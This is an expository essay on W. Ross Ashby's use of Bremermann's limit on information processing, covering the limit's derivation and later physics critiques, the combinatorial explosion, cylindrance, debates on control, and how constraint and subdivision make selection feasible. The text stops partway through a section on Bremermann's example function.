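# W. Ross Ashby on Bremermann's limit and the combinatorial explosion

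## Intelligence as selection, and the physical limit Ashby took from Bremermann

Bremermann's limit is a conjectured maximum speed at which matter can process information, about 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 1962. Within two years it was taken up by W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby thought the limit mattered even though it is far beyond the speed of any real computer. The number of combinations grows exponentially as a problem gains interacting parts (the combinatorial explosion), and a problem with a few hundred parts has more combinations than the limit would allow anyone to check. He concluded that brains and machines cannot succeed by trying every combination, so they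 have to select and to divide their problems into smaller ones.

Ashby came to the subject from medicine. The title page of his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) lists his medical degrees and his post as Director of Research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. From 1961 he wrote for the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where he worked for the rest of the decade.

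Ashby's writings on the limit run from 1964 to 1968. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* dates his first link between the limit and the control of systems to 1964, when his introductory remarks to a panel discussion appeared in *Views on General Systems Theory*. He presented the main paper, "Some Consequences of Bremermann's Limit for Information Processing Systems", at a bionics symposium in Dayton, Ohio, on 3–5 May 1966. According to Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, it was published in 1968. That year the *British Journal of Psychiatry* also published his article "The Contribution of Information Theory to Pathological Mechanisms in Psychiatry". Ashby's co-author Roger Conant reprinted both pieces in a posthumous collection, *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981).

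### Variety, constraint and selection

Ashby measured information in bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing one of N takes log2 N bits. He called the number of distinct states of a system or set its *variety*, and gave it either as a count or as the base-2 logarithm of the count. A pack of cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby used the word *constraint* for the gap between the states one can conceive of and the smaller set that occurs. British traffic lights are one of his examples. Three lamps, each lit or unlit, could show eight combinations, which is 3 bits. The lights go through only four: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. That is 2 bits, the same as two independent lamps, so the constraint is one bit. Ashby counted laws of nature as constraints too, since Newton's law excludes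 most of the planetary positions and velocities that one could write down. The idea matters later because, in his words, "when a constraint exists advantage can usually be taken of it".

Ashby measured a selection by how much it reduces variety. When a selection is made in stages, the total reduction is at most the sum of the stages. Selecting a single card from the pack takes about 5.7 bits, so someone who makes a 2-bit selection and then a 3-bit one is still 0.7 bits short, whatever method they use. A selection is *appropriate* if it does better than chance at picking an option that serves some goal.

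Ashby illustrated the practical value of the logarithm with a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take a number of centuries too long for him to write across the page. A searcher who asks once a second "is it in this half or that?" would finish in just over four minutes. His aside "assuming it possible" matters, because something has to be able to answer a question about half the universe without examining each atom in it.

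### What Ashby meant by intelligence

By 1956 Ashby thought that problem solving is "largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection". Someone solving a puzzle about how many apples John has in his sack must select the right number from all the possible numbers. A child naming a common object in an intelligence test must select the right word from all the words there are. In another test, a child asked how to look for a ball in a field must select one of the few good paths from all the possible ones. Ashby suggested that "intellectual power" may therefore be equivalent to power of appropriate selection, and that a talking black box that kept giving right answers to hard problems would show the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

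Ashby's definition of intelligence as selection excludes very little, since any answer to any question is a selection from the set of possible answers. That breadth did not matter for his purpose, which was to treat intelligence as a quantity.

In 1956 he used that quantity to argue, optimistically, that intelligence can be amplified. Suppose a man has to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year to keep it constant, which takes 36,500 one-bit selections. If he can instead make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection, it makes the corrections for him, and his power of selection has grown about 36 times. Ashby compared this with a crane, whose driver lifts the load using energy from coal.

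*What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), a paper for the Western Joint Computer Conference in Los Angeles, states the limit on intelligence more plainly. Ashby considered processes peculiar to the living brain neither intelligent nor stupid, and reserved the word "intelligent" for goal-seeking processes that show high power of appropriate selection. He held that a selector can do better than chance only by using information it has received and processed. In his view, engineers can make machines "as intelligent as we please", but the intelligence of any machine or person is limited by its capacity to receive and process information.

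The principle that processing capacity limits intelligence rules out little unless processing capacity is itself limited. Bremermann supplied a figure for that limit.

### Bremermann's derivation

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, proposed that no data-processing system, "whether artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including the mass of its power supply. By processing n bits he meant sending n bits through channels inside the system. The wires between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit are a channel, and so is the arithmetic unit, between its input and its output. The processing rate is the total number of bits per second sent through all the channels.

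He got to the number in four steps.

1. A machine can act on information only if something physical represents it: a hole in a paper tape, say, or the magnetisation of a core. Bremermann followed John von Neumann in calling such things markers. A marker with n possible states carries at most log2 n bits.

2. Let the markers be energy levels. If the machine has energy Emax available and can tell levels apart only when they differ by ΔE, it has n = Emax/ΔE steps to play with. One marker that uses the whole range carries log2(n + 1) bits, which for n = 8 is about 3.2. Two markers with half the energy each carry about 4.6 bits between them. Eight markers with one step each carry 8. Splitting the energy as finely as possible is best, and it yields n bits.

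3. A machine of mass m has at most the energy mc^2, by Einstein's equation. For one gram that is about 9 × 10^20 ergs, which Bremermann rounded up to 10^21.

4. Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for energy and time, in the form ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant, sets the smallest ΔE. A measurement that lasts Δt cannot, on Bremermann's reading, resolve energies finer than h/Δt. The machine therefore handles at most Emax Δt/h bits in the time Δt.

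Dividing by the time gives the rate:

mc^2/h < 10^21 / (6.6 × 10^-27) ≈ 1.5 × 10^47 bits per second for one gram

Bremermann rounded this up again, to 2 × 10^47. Without the rounding it is 1.36 × 10^47. Using parallel channels does not help, because they all share the same total energy.

To see what the figure allows, he imagined a computer the size of the Earth, with a mass just under 6 × 10^27 grams. It would process about 1.2 × 10^75 bits per second. A year has about π × 10^7 seconds, and he put the Earth's age at up to 10^10 years, or 3 × 10^17 seconds. Multiplying the rate by this time gives roughly 4 × 10^92 bits, so he wrote that such a computer could not have processed more than about 10^93 bits in the Earth's history. A problem that requires processing more bits than this is *transcomputational*.

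Bremermann thought his estimate was generous, because some of the mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and accurate work needs redundancy. He checked it against Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, which gave the same rate only if the signal was exactly as strong as the noise and "noise" meant quantum fluctuations. He called the result a conjecture because his argument did not "penetrate all the ramifications of the problem".

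### Its standing in physics

Step 4 is wrong as it stands, because the uncertainty relation for energy and time does not require a measurement of energy to accuracy ΔE to take a time h/ΔE. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted that interpretation in 1961, and Lloyd calls it a fallacy in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The relation instead limits how quickly a system can change. A quantum state with energy spread ΔE needs at least a time h/4ΔE to evolve into an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the original.

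The check against Shannon's formula has also been criticized. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), the physicist Jacob Bekenstein soon objected to equating Shannon's noise energy with quantum energy uncertainty. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) calls the identification "rather cavalier".

So the derivation fails, but a better argument gives nearly the same number. The corrected uncertainty relation is not enough, because a system can have a small average energy but a huge spread in energy, ΔE, and the bound h/4ΔE then permits very fast change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least the time h/4E to reach an orthogonal state, however widely its energy is spread.

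The proof is short. Write the initial state as a sum of energy states E_n with weights |c_n|^2. The overlap between the state at time t and the initial state is then S(t) = Σ |c_n|^2 exp(−2πiE_n t/h), and the two are orthogonal when S(t) = 0. For every x ≥ 0 it holds that cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h and therefore t ≥ h/4E. A system that passes through a long sequence of distinct states, instead of alternating between two, can go through at most 2E/h of them per second.

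Lloyd turned the theorem into a limit on computers. If each logical operation takes its gate to an orthogonal state, a machine with energy E can carry out at most 4E/h operations per second. For one kilogram, with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second, or 5.4 × 10^47 per gram, which is four times c^2/h. Like Bremermann's figure, it does not depend on whether the machine works in series or in parallel. Bremermann, however, counted bits in transit, whereas Lloyd counted operations. The closeness of the two results is also less impressive than it looks, because energy divided by Planck's constant is a frequency, and anyone who bounds a rate by an energy will probably end up within a small factor of E/h.

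A more serious difficulty affects Lloyd's version as well. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, challenged the assumption that every operation needs a new orthogonal state. He described a quantum system with a built-in clock that counts the gates, the elementary steps of a quantum computation. The clock starts as a broad wave spread over about as many readings as the computation has gates, rather than at one definite reading. The wave barely changes from one gate to the next, and the whole system passes through only about three orthogonal states during the computation, regardless of the number of gates. The ratio of computing speed to energy therefore has no upper bound.

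Jordan still thought it unlikely that computers could be infinitely fast. Limits on speed return if there is a maximum density for quantum bits and a maximum speed for signals between them, because even neighbouring bits then need some time to interact. He left open whether his scheme would survive noise, and whether speed could still grow without bound if the forces between the parts had a fixed strength. But energy alone, which is all Bremermann used, does not limit computing speed.

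Physicists still use limits of this type. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) takes 4Et/h as the maximum number of operations in a time t, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists Bremermann's bound beside the Margolus–Levitin theorem as a fundamental limit on processing. Familiar systems run far below Bremermann's limit, which is about 10^52 operations per second for a 70-kilogram body. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that the chemistry of a human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, counting each making or breaking of a molecular bond as one operation.

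Bremermann's figure of 2 × 10^47 seems to be a reasonable order of magnitude for machines in which each step leaves a distinguishable mark, but apparently nobody has proved it for every machine physics permits. Other assumptions give different limits. Bremermann described the conjecture to W. W. Bledsoe in November 1960. Bledsoe combined it with the speed of light and the density of ordinary matter, and found that no computer can fetch an item from memory in less than 10^-20 seconds, which limits a strictly serial machine to about 10^20 steps per second. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) includes gravity and arrives at about 10^43 bits per second for a serial processor of any mass.

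### Whether the constant matters

The ceilings differ by a factor of 10^23, but this hardly matters for Ashby's purpose because the demand he compared them with grows exponentially. If checking each setting of n two-way switches takes at least one bit of processing, searching all of them takes at least 2^n bits, so each doubling of capacity allows for exactly one more switch.

| Total capacity in bits | Most switches an exhaustive search can cover |
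|---|---|
| 10^69 (10^24 times less than Bremermann's total) | 229 |
| 10^93 (Bremermann's total) | 308 |
| 4 × 10^93 | 310 |
| 10^100 (the round figure Ashby preferred) | 332 |
| 10^186 (Bremermann's total squared) | 617 |

Bremermann's own example of a large search was a mosaic of 100 × 100 cells, each black or white, which has about 10^3000 patterns. His constant would have to be wrong by some 2,900 powers of ten to bring that search within reach. In a borderline case such as chess, a large enough revision of the physics would change the conclusion. His figure for the possible move sequences, 10^120, is only 27 powers of ten beyond the capacity of the Earth-sized computer.

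Cryptography provides a recent test of the point, since finding a secret key of n bits is a search problem with 2^n candidates. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, Riedinger (2026) calculated how much energy such a search must take. He notes that counting orthogonal states doesn't give a useful bound for a quantum computer, because a quantum search may pass from its starting state to a distinguishable one only once. He therefore derived a separate bound on the work a closed, self-powered machine needs to find the key in a given time. Under this bound, even a machine that converted all the matter within the cosmic event horizon into energy and searched until stars stop forming could not be certain of finding a key longer than about 830 bits.

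The same calculation shows that a 128-bit key is vulnerable, in principle, to exhaustive search by a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, the standard method of quantum search, needs about 2^(n/2) steps to find an n-bit key, while a classical search needs 2^n. Riedinger estimates that a conventional 65-megawatt data centre would have less than a 1% chance of finding a single 128-bit key in five years. Within the physical limits, a quantum computer with a 6.5-kilowatt supply could find the same key in under a nanosecond.

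## Why the limit rules out exhaustive search

Ashby became interested in these quantities after building a machine he could not understand. Around 1954 he took 100 double triodes, a kind of electronic valve, and gave each one three inputs and two outputs so that he could join them into any network. He spent two years trying and failing to understand what the network was doing or what he could get it to do. In his chapter of *Trends in General Systems Theory* (1972), edited by the systems scientist George Klir, he blamed the amount of information that had to pass between him and the machine. Even if each valve had only two states, the network had 2^100 states, or about 10^30. Ashby could not run through that many, though a gram of matter working at Bremermann's rate could do so in far less than a second.

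Reconstructed from that chapter and from Ashby's panel remarks of 1964, the argument has four premises.

1. No piece of matter can process more than about 10^47 bits per second per gram.
2. Brains and computers are pieces of matter, with limited mass and limited time.
3. A system of n parts, each of which can take k values, has k^n possible states.
4. Anyone who studies such a system as a whole, assuming nothing in advance about how its parts interact, has to process at least one bit for every state.

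Nobody can therefore study a system of more than a few hundred freely interacting parts by exhaustive search, whatever brain or computer they use.

Ashby wrote that Bremermann had "shown" the first premise, although Bremermann himself called it a conjecture. The second is hard to deny unless one thinks that minds work partly outside matter, and Ashby applied the limit to anything material, "whether as computer or brain". To turn the rate into a total, he allowed tons of computer and centuries of time and arrived at about 10^70 bits. This total is generous, since one ton running for a century would process about 3 × 10^62 bits at his rate, and reaching 10^70 in that time would take some 30 million tons. The third premise is arithmetic. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, so that premise needs the closest examination.

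### What interaction costs

Ashby's traffic lights show where the one bit per state comes from. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about them wants to find out which of the eight combinations of lamps occur. The observer has to ask about each combination separately, which takes eight yes-or-no answers, because the lamps are not independent: whether yellow may be lit depends on whether green is. If the lamps were independent, six answers would be enough, because the observer could ask whether each lamp is ever on and whether it is ever off.

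Ashby's general result is that identifying the behaviour of n variables with k values each takes kn bits if the variables do not interact and k^n bits if they may interact in any way. For three two-valued variables, these numbers are 6 and 8, but for 1,000 they are 2,000 and about 10^300. He considered a system of 1,000 variables small compared with a slum of 10,000 people or a brain, which he put at 10^10 neurons.

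His most striking example is the retina. Physiologists had found that the signal the brain gets about one point of an image depends on other points, so they had begun to study how the whole retina reacts to light rather than how a single point does. Ashby imagined a retina of a million cells, each active or inactive, and a single cell in the brain's cortex that either fires or does not. Knowing how this system behaves means knowing whether the cortical cell fires for each of the retina's 2^1,000,000 states. That takes about 10^300,000 bits, which is too many for a larger computer to help.

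Ashby counted the bits a physiologist needs in terms of *least safe capacity*, his term for the information a channel must be able to carry if any of the possibilities may come up and there is no time to average over many messages. He explained it with a lighthouse keeper who has to signal what each arriving ship needs. Ships need a pilot 94% of the time, and customs, a health inspector or the police the rest of the time. Because the four messages are so unequal in frequency, they carry only 0.415 bits each on average, but the keeper must be ready to send any of them every time, which takes 2 bits.

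For the lighthouse, this is the right measure. For the retina, it means allowing for every conceivable wiring between a million cells and the cortex, including wirings that no embryo could grow. A physiologist who already knows that each cell is directly influenced only by its neighbours has far fewer possibilities to distinguish. Ashby knew this, and said that the figure held "without further special conditions". Studying the retina with no assumptions therefore requires 10^300,000 bits, and premise 4 is true only if it includes that qualification.

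Ashby applied the same reasoning to design. Someone planning an air-traffic control system with 1,000 two-valued inputs and 1,000 two-valued outputs must choose one function from all those that turn inputs into outputs. If any function might be wanted, the choice takes 1,000 × 2^1000 bits, or about 10^304. Cutting the outputs from 1,000 to one still leaves about 10^301 bits. Ashby advised designers to fear complexity at the inputs, since each extra two-valued input doubles the number of bits required.

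### Twenty by twenty lamps

In 1964 Ashby used a higher limit, telling the panel that "Everything material stops at 10^100" (quoted in Thomas Fischer's *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*). Bremermann's rate does not support this statement if it is taken literally. The 10^73 atoms that Ashby allowed for the visible universe would weigh about 2 × 10^49 grams if they were all hydrogen, and at Bremermann's rate they would process 10^100 bits in under an hour. The limit is still safe enough for anything people might build, because it equals the output of ten million Earth-sized computers, each running for the age of the Earth.

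Ashby's example was an array of 20 by 20 lamps, each on or off. It has 2^400 states, or about 10^120. He then asked about a *criterion*, a rule that divides the states into those that have some property and those that lack it. "More than half the lamps are lit" is a criterion, and so is "the lit lamps form a letter of the alphabet". Every way of sorting the states into two groups counts, so there are 2^(2^400) criteria. Ashby pointed out that even a much smaller number, a one followed by 10^80 zeros, could not be written out in full, because the universe has too few atoms to hold the digits.

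It is easy to run several different costs together here.

| Task | Cost | Within 10^100? |
|---|---|---|
| Name one state of the array | 400 bits | Yes |
| Inspect every state | About 10^120 steps | No |
| Pick out one arbitrary criterion | About 10^120 bits | No |

Naming a state takes only 400 bits, one per lamp. Picking out an arbitrary criterion takes as much processing as inspecting every state, because such a criterion is a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each state. There are 2^(2^400) possible criteria, so picking one out takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, or 2^400 bits, which is still too many to process.

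Ashby's result concerns arbitrary criteria. It shows that almost all of them are out of reach, but not that any particular criterion anyone cares about is among them. Most criteria on 2^400 states have no short description, because descriptions of up to 10^100 bits can distinguish at most about 2^(10^100) criteria, a vanishingly small share of the total. But some criteria, such as "more than half the lamps are lit", take only a few words to state. A person who wants to sort pictures on a lamp array presumably has a reason, and can usually put that reason into words.

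The array is also a borderline case if the whole universe is used as a computer. Astronomers now estimate that the observable universe contains closer to 10^80 atoms than 10^73. At Bremermann's rate, that much matter could inspect 10^120 states in a few billion years. Adding one row and one column of lamps would multiply the time by two trillion.

### Klir's thresholds

In a table that Fischer reprints, Klir gives the largest numbers of variables whose combinations can all be tested without exceeding Bremermann's own total of 10^93 bits.

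| Values per variable | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | 308 | 194 | 154 | 133 | 119 | 110 | 102 | 97 | 93 |

A search for a function reaches the limit at much smaller sizes than a search through states, as Klir showed with a problem from computer design. An engineer wants to build a circuit with n two-valued inputs and n two-valued outputs from as few copies as possible of one standard module. Working backwards from each output, the engineer has to decide which functions of the inputs should feed the module. For a module with two inputs, there are up to n × 2^(2^(n+1)) candidates. With six circuit inputs that is 2 × 10^39, with seven 8 × 10^77, and with eight 10^155, which is far beyond 10^93 even though the circuit is tiny. Klir added that there would still be too many if only one in a million of them were real solutions.

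Ashby concluded that the eight-input problem is "practically unsolvable", but his count shows only that nobody can solve it by listing the candidates. Some other method might never need to list them. The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* raises this point against the limit in general and gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Brute force is hopeless even for numbers of modest size, but mathematicians routinely use much better methods. The same post retells a story from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, about his first program, which was meant to find a route by which a knight visits every square of a chessboard. Just before running it, he realised that trying every move would take about 10^25 years.

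In 1962, Bremermann wrote that theorem proving and problem solving lead to exponentially growing "problem trees", and he expected that speed alone would not overcome the difficulty. This leaves open how much cleverer methods might help. The number of candidates is a lower bound on the work of an exhaustive search, and that bound is enough for Ashby's argument as long as its conclusion is about exhaustive search.

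### Cylindrance and the journal entries

Ashby also tried to explain why some relations are harder to specify than others. In 1963, in *Volume 23 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, he introduced *cylindrance*, the number of variables that one must consider together to specify a relation. For example, a rule that no two people at a table may wear the same colour has a cylindrance of two, because checking every pair is enough however many people there are.

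Traffic lights have a cylindrance of three. An inspector who could look at only two lamps at a time, and who knew which pairs of readings were normal, would catch red and green lit together. But if all three lamps failed, every pair would look normal, because any two lamps are dark when the third is lit. The inspector would have to look at all three lamps at once to see that something was wrong.

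The ashby.info archive page *Bremermann's limit* lists two journal entries in which Ashby connected such questions with the physical limit. In 1965 he wrote that it is physically impossible to select one thing from more than 10^(10^47). Such a selection takes about 3.3 × 10^47 bits, which one gram can process in a second or two at Bremermann's rate. Ashby's summary mentions no mass or time, and it is too strict as a limit on every selection, since a kilogram of matter running for an hour could select from a far larger set. The form of the bound is still useful because it applies to the size of the set, whatever the set contains.

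In 1966 Ashby wrote that "we cannot study any arbitrary relation of cylindrance higher than 270". If the variables have two values each, an arbitrary relation among 270 of them is a list of 2^270 yes-or-no answers, or about 2 × 10^81 bits. The summary again gives no mass or time. An Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's rate would need about 18 days to process that many bits, so 270 is the same kind of limit as the 232 two-valued variables that 10^70 bits would allow and the 332 that 10^100 would. Ashby seems to have chosen a new ceiling each time, but the choice made little difference to the number of variables.

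A relation with high cylindrance can still be easy to study. For example, the rule that an even number of the 400 lamps must be lit has a cylindrance of 400, since someone who sees only 399 lamps cannot tell whether it holds. But anyone who sees all 400 can check it by counting the lit ones. The bound of 270 applies to arbitrary relations, which nobody can summarise in a rule like this one.

Leaving out variables does not reliably lower the cylindrance either. In 1965 Ashby found an example in which ignoring a variable raises it from two to any chosen number. A simple case with the same effect is an array of 400 lamps with a dial that always points to a lit lamp. One can check this relation by comparing the dial with one lamp at a time. If the dial is ignored, the remaining rule is that at least one lamp is lit, which involves all 400 lamps together. A scientist who fails to measure the one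 variable that organises a system may therefore face a much harder problem than if they had measured it.

Beside the 1966 entry on cylindrance, Ashby noted that the classic test for a cause becomes invalid in a complex system. His summary doesn't elaborate, but his 1972 chapter suggests what he had in mind. The rule in classical science was to vary one factor at a time. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who worked on agricultural soils, objected that plots treated with nitrogen alone and plots treated with phosphate alone cannot show what the two would do together. Suppose that a bell rings only when all 400 lamps are lit. Switching lamp 1 on and off makes no difference to the bell unless the other 399 are all lit. An experimenter who holds the others fixed will almost certainly conclude that lamp 1 has no effect, and would have to repeat the test in 2^399 settings to rule out an exception by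 experiment alone. The result of a one-factor test therefore holds for the setting in which it was obtained, and extending it to other settings requires some reason to think that the interactions are limited.

### Glanville, Fischer and the cost of control

The cybernetician and design theorist Ranulph Glanville used Ashby's lamp array to argue that strict control of people is futile. He started from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which in Fischer's wording requires a controller to have at least as many states as the thing it controls. Glanville thought the two numbers should be equal because control runs in both directions. For example, a thermostat switches the heater on, and the heater's warmth then switches the thermostat. He added that the universe has too few atoms to mark each state of the lamp array, and that nobody could therefore satisfy the law for it.

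Glanville made a similar case about teaching. In 1979 M. Robinson calculated that a class of 30 pupils, each with 100 possible states, has 10^60 states, and said that processing them would require a computer with at least the mass of the Earth. This is wrong by Bremermann's figures, since a ton of matter could process 10^60 bits in about two months. Glanville allowed each pupil a billion brain states, which brings the class to 10^270, well past the limit. He concluded that a teacher cannot match the variety of a class and should aim for something more like a conversation.

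Fischer objects that a system can be controlled without running through all its states. A lecturer facing eight light switches will try perhaps a dozen of the 256 settings and stop at one that is good enough. Expert solvers finish a Rubik's cube in well under 100 moves, whereas displaying all its configurations at one a second would take 100 times the age of the universe. His best example is the screen on which he typed the paper, which has 5,184,000 pixels (2,880 by 1,800) with 30 bits of colour each. Fischer's printed count of its states swaps the base and the exponent. The correct number is (2^30)^5,184,000, or about 10^46,800,000, which is far more than the lamp array has. Yet an ordinary computer can set the screen to any of these states 60 times a second, because each new picture takes only about 156 million bits, 30 for each pixel.

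This refutes Glanville's argument from the lamps. He confused the computation needed to inspect every state, and at times the number of criteria, with what it takes to put the system into a particular state. A controller needs 400 switches to have requisite variety for 400 lamps. Even his school class, with 10^270 states, has a variety of only about 900 bits. It is fair to ask whether a teacher can respond to 900 bits' worth of differences among pupils, but Bremermann's limit is irrelevant to that question. Fischer himself kept Glanville's recommendation and defended it on ethical grounds.

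Glanville gave another example, which he credited to the architect Christopher Alexander. If there are 10^20 possible materials and a designer wants the best five for building a room, there are about 10^100 combinations to compare. Comparing them all to find the best is an exhaustive search, and the limit does rule it out.

Most of Ashby's argument still stands. His lamps illustrated the difficulty of picking out a criterion, and Fischer agrees that this is a real problem for the systems theorist. But Ashby was slightly less careful than this defence suggests. In the 1972 chapter he asked how much information an experimenter needs "either to study a system or to control it", and answered k^n bits for both, which is too high for control in most cases. The screen needs only 156 million bits per picture because someone has already decided what it should show.

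The larger figure returns when a controller has to work out its response from what it observes. Suppose the 400 lamps are warning lights in a power station, and an operator must either shut the plant down or leave it running. Reading the panel takes 400 bits, and acting on it takes one more. But if the right decision could depend on the lamps in any way at all, the operator's manual would need a separate entry for each of the 2^400 patterns of lamps, and nobody could write it. Real manuals are short because their writers know that most of the lights have little to do with one another.

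## How constraint and subdivision make selection possible

People cope with far more than 400 warning lights when they drive through cities, learn languages and play chess, even though their brains are made of matter and so fall under Bremermann's limit. In *The Contribution of Information Theory to Pathological Mechanisms in Psychiatry*, Ashby (1968) reasoned that because brains handle such problems but cannot search them exhaustively, they must use methods that need far less processing. He thought the main one was to divide a task into *sub-processes*, parts that can each be carried out without reference to the others.

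Early in the article, an engineer remarks that nobody can get ten manoeuvres out of a satellite with only five signals. The engineer knows this from counting, without knowing which signal drives which manoeuvre. Ashby similarly infers a limit on how much processing the brain's methods can need, without identifying those methods.

### A thousand choices

Dividing a problem into parts that can be tested separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. A machine with 1,000 two-way switches that runs only when every switch is in the right position has 2^1000 possible settings, or about 10^301. An operator who can see only whether the machine runs may have to try them all. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer, at one bit per trial, could try about one in 10^208 of them in the age of the Earth. If each switch had a lamp that lit when that switch was right, the operator could try each switch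 in both positions and finish after at most 2,000 trials.

The operator has to make the same 1,000-bit selection in both cases, but learns a different amount from each trial. Testing one switch settles one bit when each switch has its own lamp, whereas a failed trial without the lamps rules out only one setting among 10^301.

A problem may also divide only partway, into groups of switches with one lamp per group.

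| Separate groups | Switches in each group | Most trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10^301 |
| 2 | 500 | 6.5 × 10^150 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| 100 | 10 | 102,400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

The size of the largest group matters most. Splitting the problem into two halves still leaves it too large to solve, but any computer can easily handle groups of ten.

Ashby had done a similar calculation in the early 1950s, before Bremermann published his limit. He had built a machine called the homeostat, whose four interacting units changed their own settings at random until the whole became stable. If such a machine takes one second on average to find settings that suit one environment, and any given settings have a one-in-ten chance of suiting each further environment, then finding settings that suit three environments at once takes about a minute and a half. Finding settings that suit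 twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. Children adapt to many more situations than that in twenty years, so Ashby concluded that the parts of a brain must be able to adapt separately and keep what they have learned. Ashby (1956), in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, noted that he had proved this separation necessary, and that the proof was better than the one in his first book.

Ashby did not want the parts to be completely separate. A learner driver may swerve towards the pavement when changing gear and has to learn to keep steering separate from gear changes, but steering must still respond to what the driver sees. Separation also has a drawback, because what one part learns may not carry over to another. Ashby quoted an experiment in which a sea anemone received pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials it rejected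 the paper. When the experimenter moved to the other side, the anemone accepted the paper again and had to relearn the difference.

### Chess, logic and a French dictionary

Ashby's first piece of evidence in the 1968 article is that people play chess as a series of aims. The usual figure of 10^120 move sequences corresponds to forty pairs of moves with a thousand possibilities for each pair. If a player could split the game into ten aims, each taking four pairs of moves, the player would have only 10^12 sequences to consider for each aim and 10^13 in all. The saving depends on being able to judge each aim by itself, which isn't possible when, for example, winning a pawn exposes the king.

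His second example is a program for finding checkmates that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, and Peter Simon described in 1962. The program considers mainly checks, and first tries those that leave the opponent the fewest replies. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead for both sides means examining about 6.6 × 10^11 sequences. With only three checks to try each time and two replies to each, the number drops to 1,296. This method mostly leaves sequences out rather than dividing the problem into parts, and a program that looks only at checks will miss any mate that begins with another kind of move.

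The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s, is a better example of division. It works backwards from the theorem, looking for a simpler statement from which the theorem would follow, and then tries to prove that statement in the same way. Most of the many statements that follow from the axioms have nothing to do with the theorem, so working backwards avoids a lot of useless work. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Bremermann had also mentioned Newell, Shaw and Simon's success in his 1962 paper. He called any method that helps to eliminate unpromising possibilities "heuristical", and expected that a theory of such methods would be needed.

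These programs prove that economical methods exist for some hard problems. They are weaker evidence about the brain, which might use quite different ones.

Ashby also estimated how much processing an ordinary task needs. A person who finds a French word and translates it, he calculated, uses only 2 to 3 bits per second, while at least 500,000 bits per second enter through each optic nerve. Selecting one entry from a dictionary of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so someone who finds the word in six seconds is selecting at 2.5 bits per second. Conant reprinted Ashby's 1968 *BioScience* article on the subject, "Information-Processing in Everyday Human Activity".

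The gap fits Ashby's account, since almost nothing that enters the eyes is relevant to choosing a French word. But the 2 to 3 bits measure only the selection that the task requires, and the brain may process far more than that to make it. For example, they don't include the work of recognising a printed letter from any angle and in any light, which is a hard problem in itself.

Later measurements also show that the rate is low. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second, compared with about 48 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. According to the paper, people take in about 100,000,000 times as much information as they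 use in this way, a ratio it calls "largely unexplained". The paper also raises the question of why people can do only one thing at a time when their peripheral nerves handle thousands of items in parallel. Subdivision alone doesn't explain this, because separate sub-processes could in principle run side by side.

### Where the savings come from

The typist's rate is low because of constraint, the gap between what is conceivable and what occurs. Ashby illustrates constraint in the psychiatry article with a chessboard. Sixty-four squares, each black or white, can form 2^64 patterns, so an arbitrary pattern takes 64 bits to describe. But a few bits are enough to regenerate a real chessboard, since they need to give only the colour of one corner and the rule that neighbouring squares differ, and the same rule would work for a board of a million squares.

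The squares of a chessboard are completely dependent on one another, since the colour of one fixes the colours of all the others. So a problem becomes unmanageable when the interaction between its parts could take any form, not merely because the parts interact. The switches that each have their own lamp are constrained differently. The right position for one does not depend on the positions of the rest, and this independence allows the problem to be subdivided.

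A constraint is useful only to someone who knows about it or can find it. A person who has never seen a chessboard and refuses to guess must look at all 64 squares before being sure of the pattern. The pattern saves them work afterwards, when they remember the board, describe it to somebody else or make another. Similarly, the operator of the 1,000 switches needs the lamps, or some other way to tell that one switch is right while the others are still wrong.

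### Bremermann's points of stagnation

Bremermann had already described a problem in which testing the parts separately gives the wrong answer. His function f has two variables, each either 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when both variables are 1, 1/2 when both are 0, and 0 when they differ.

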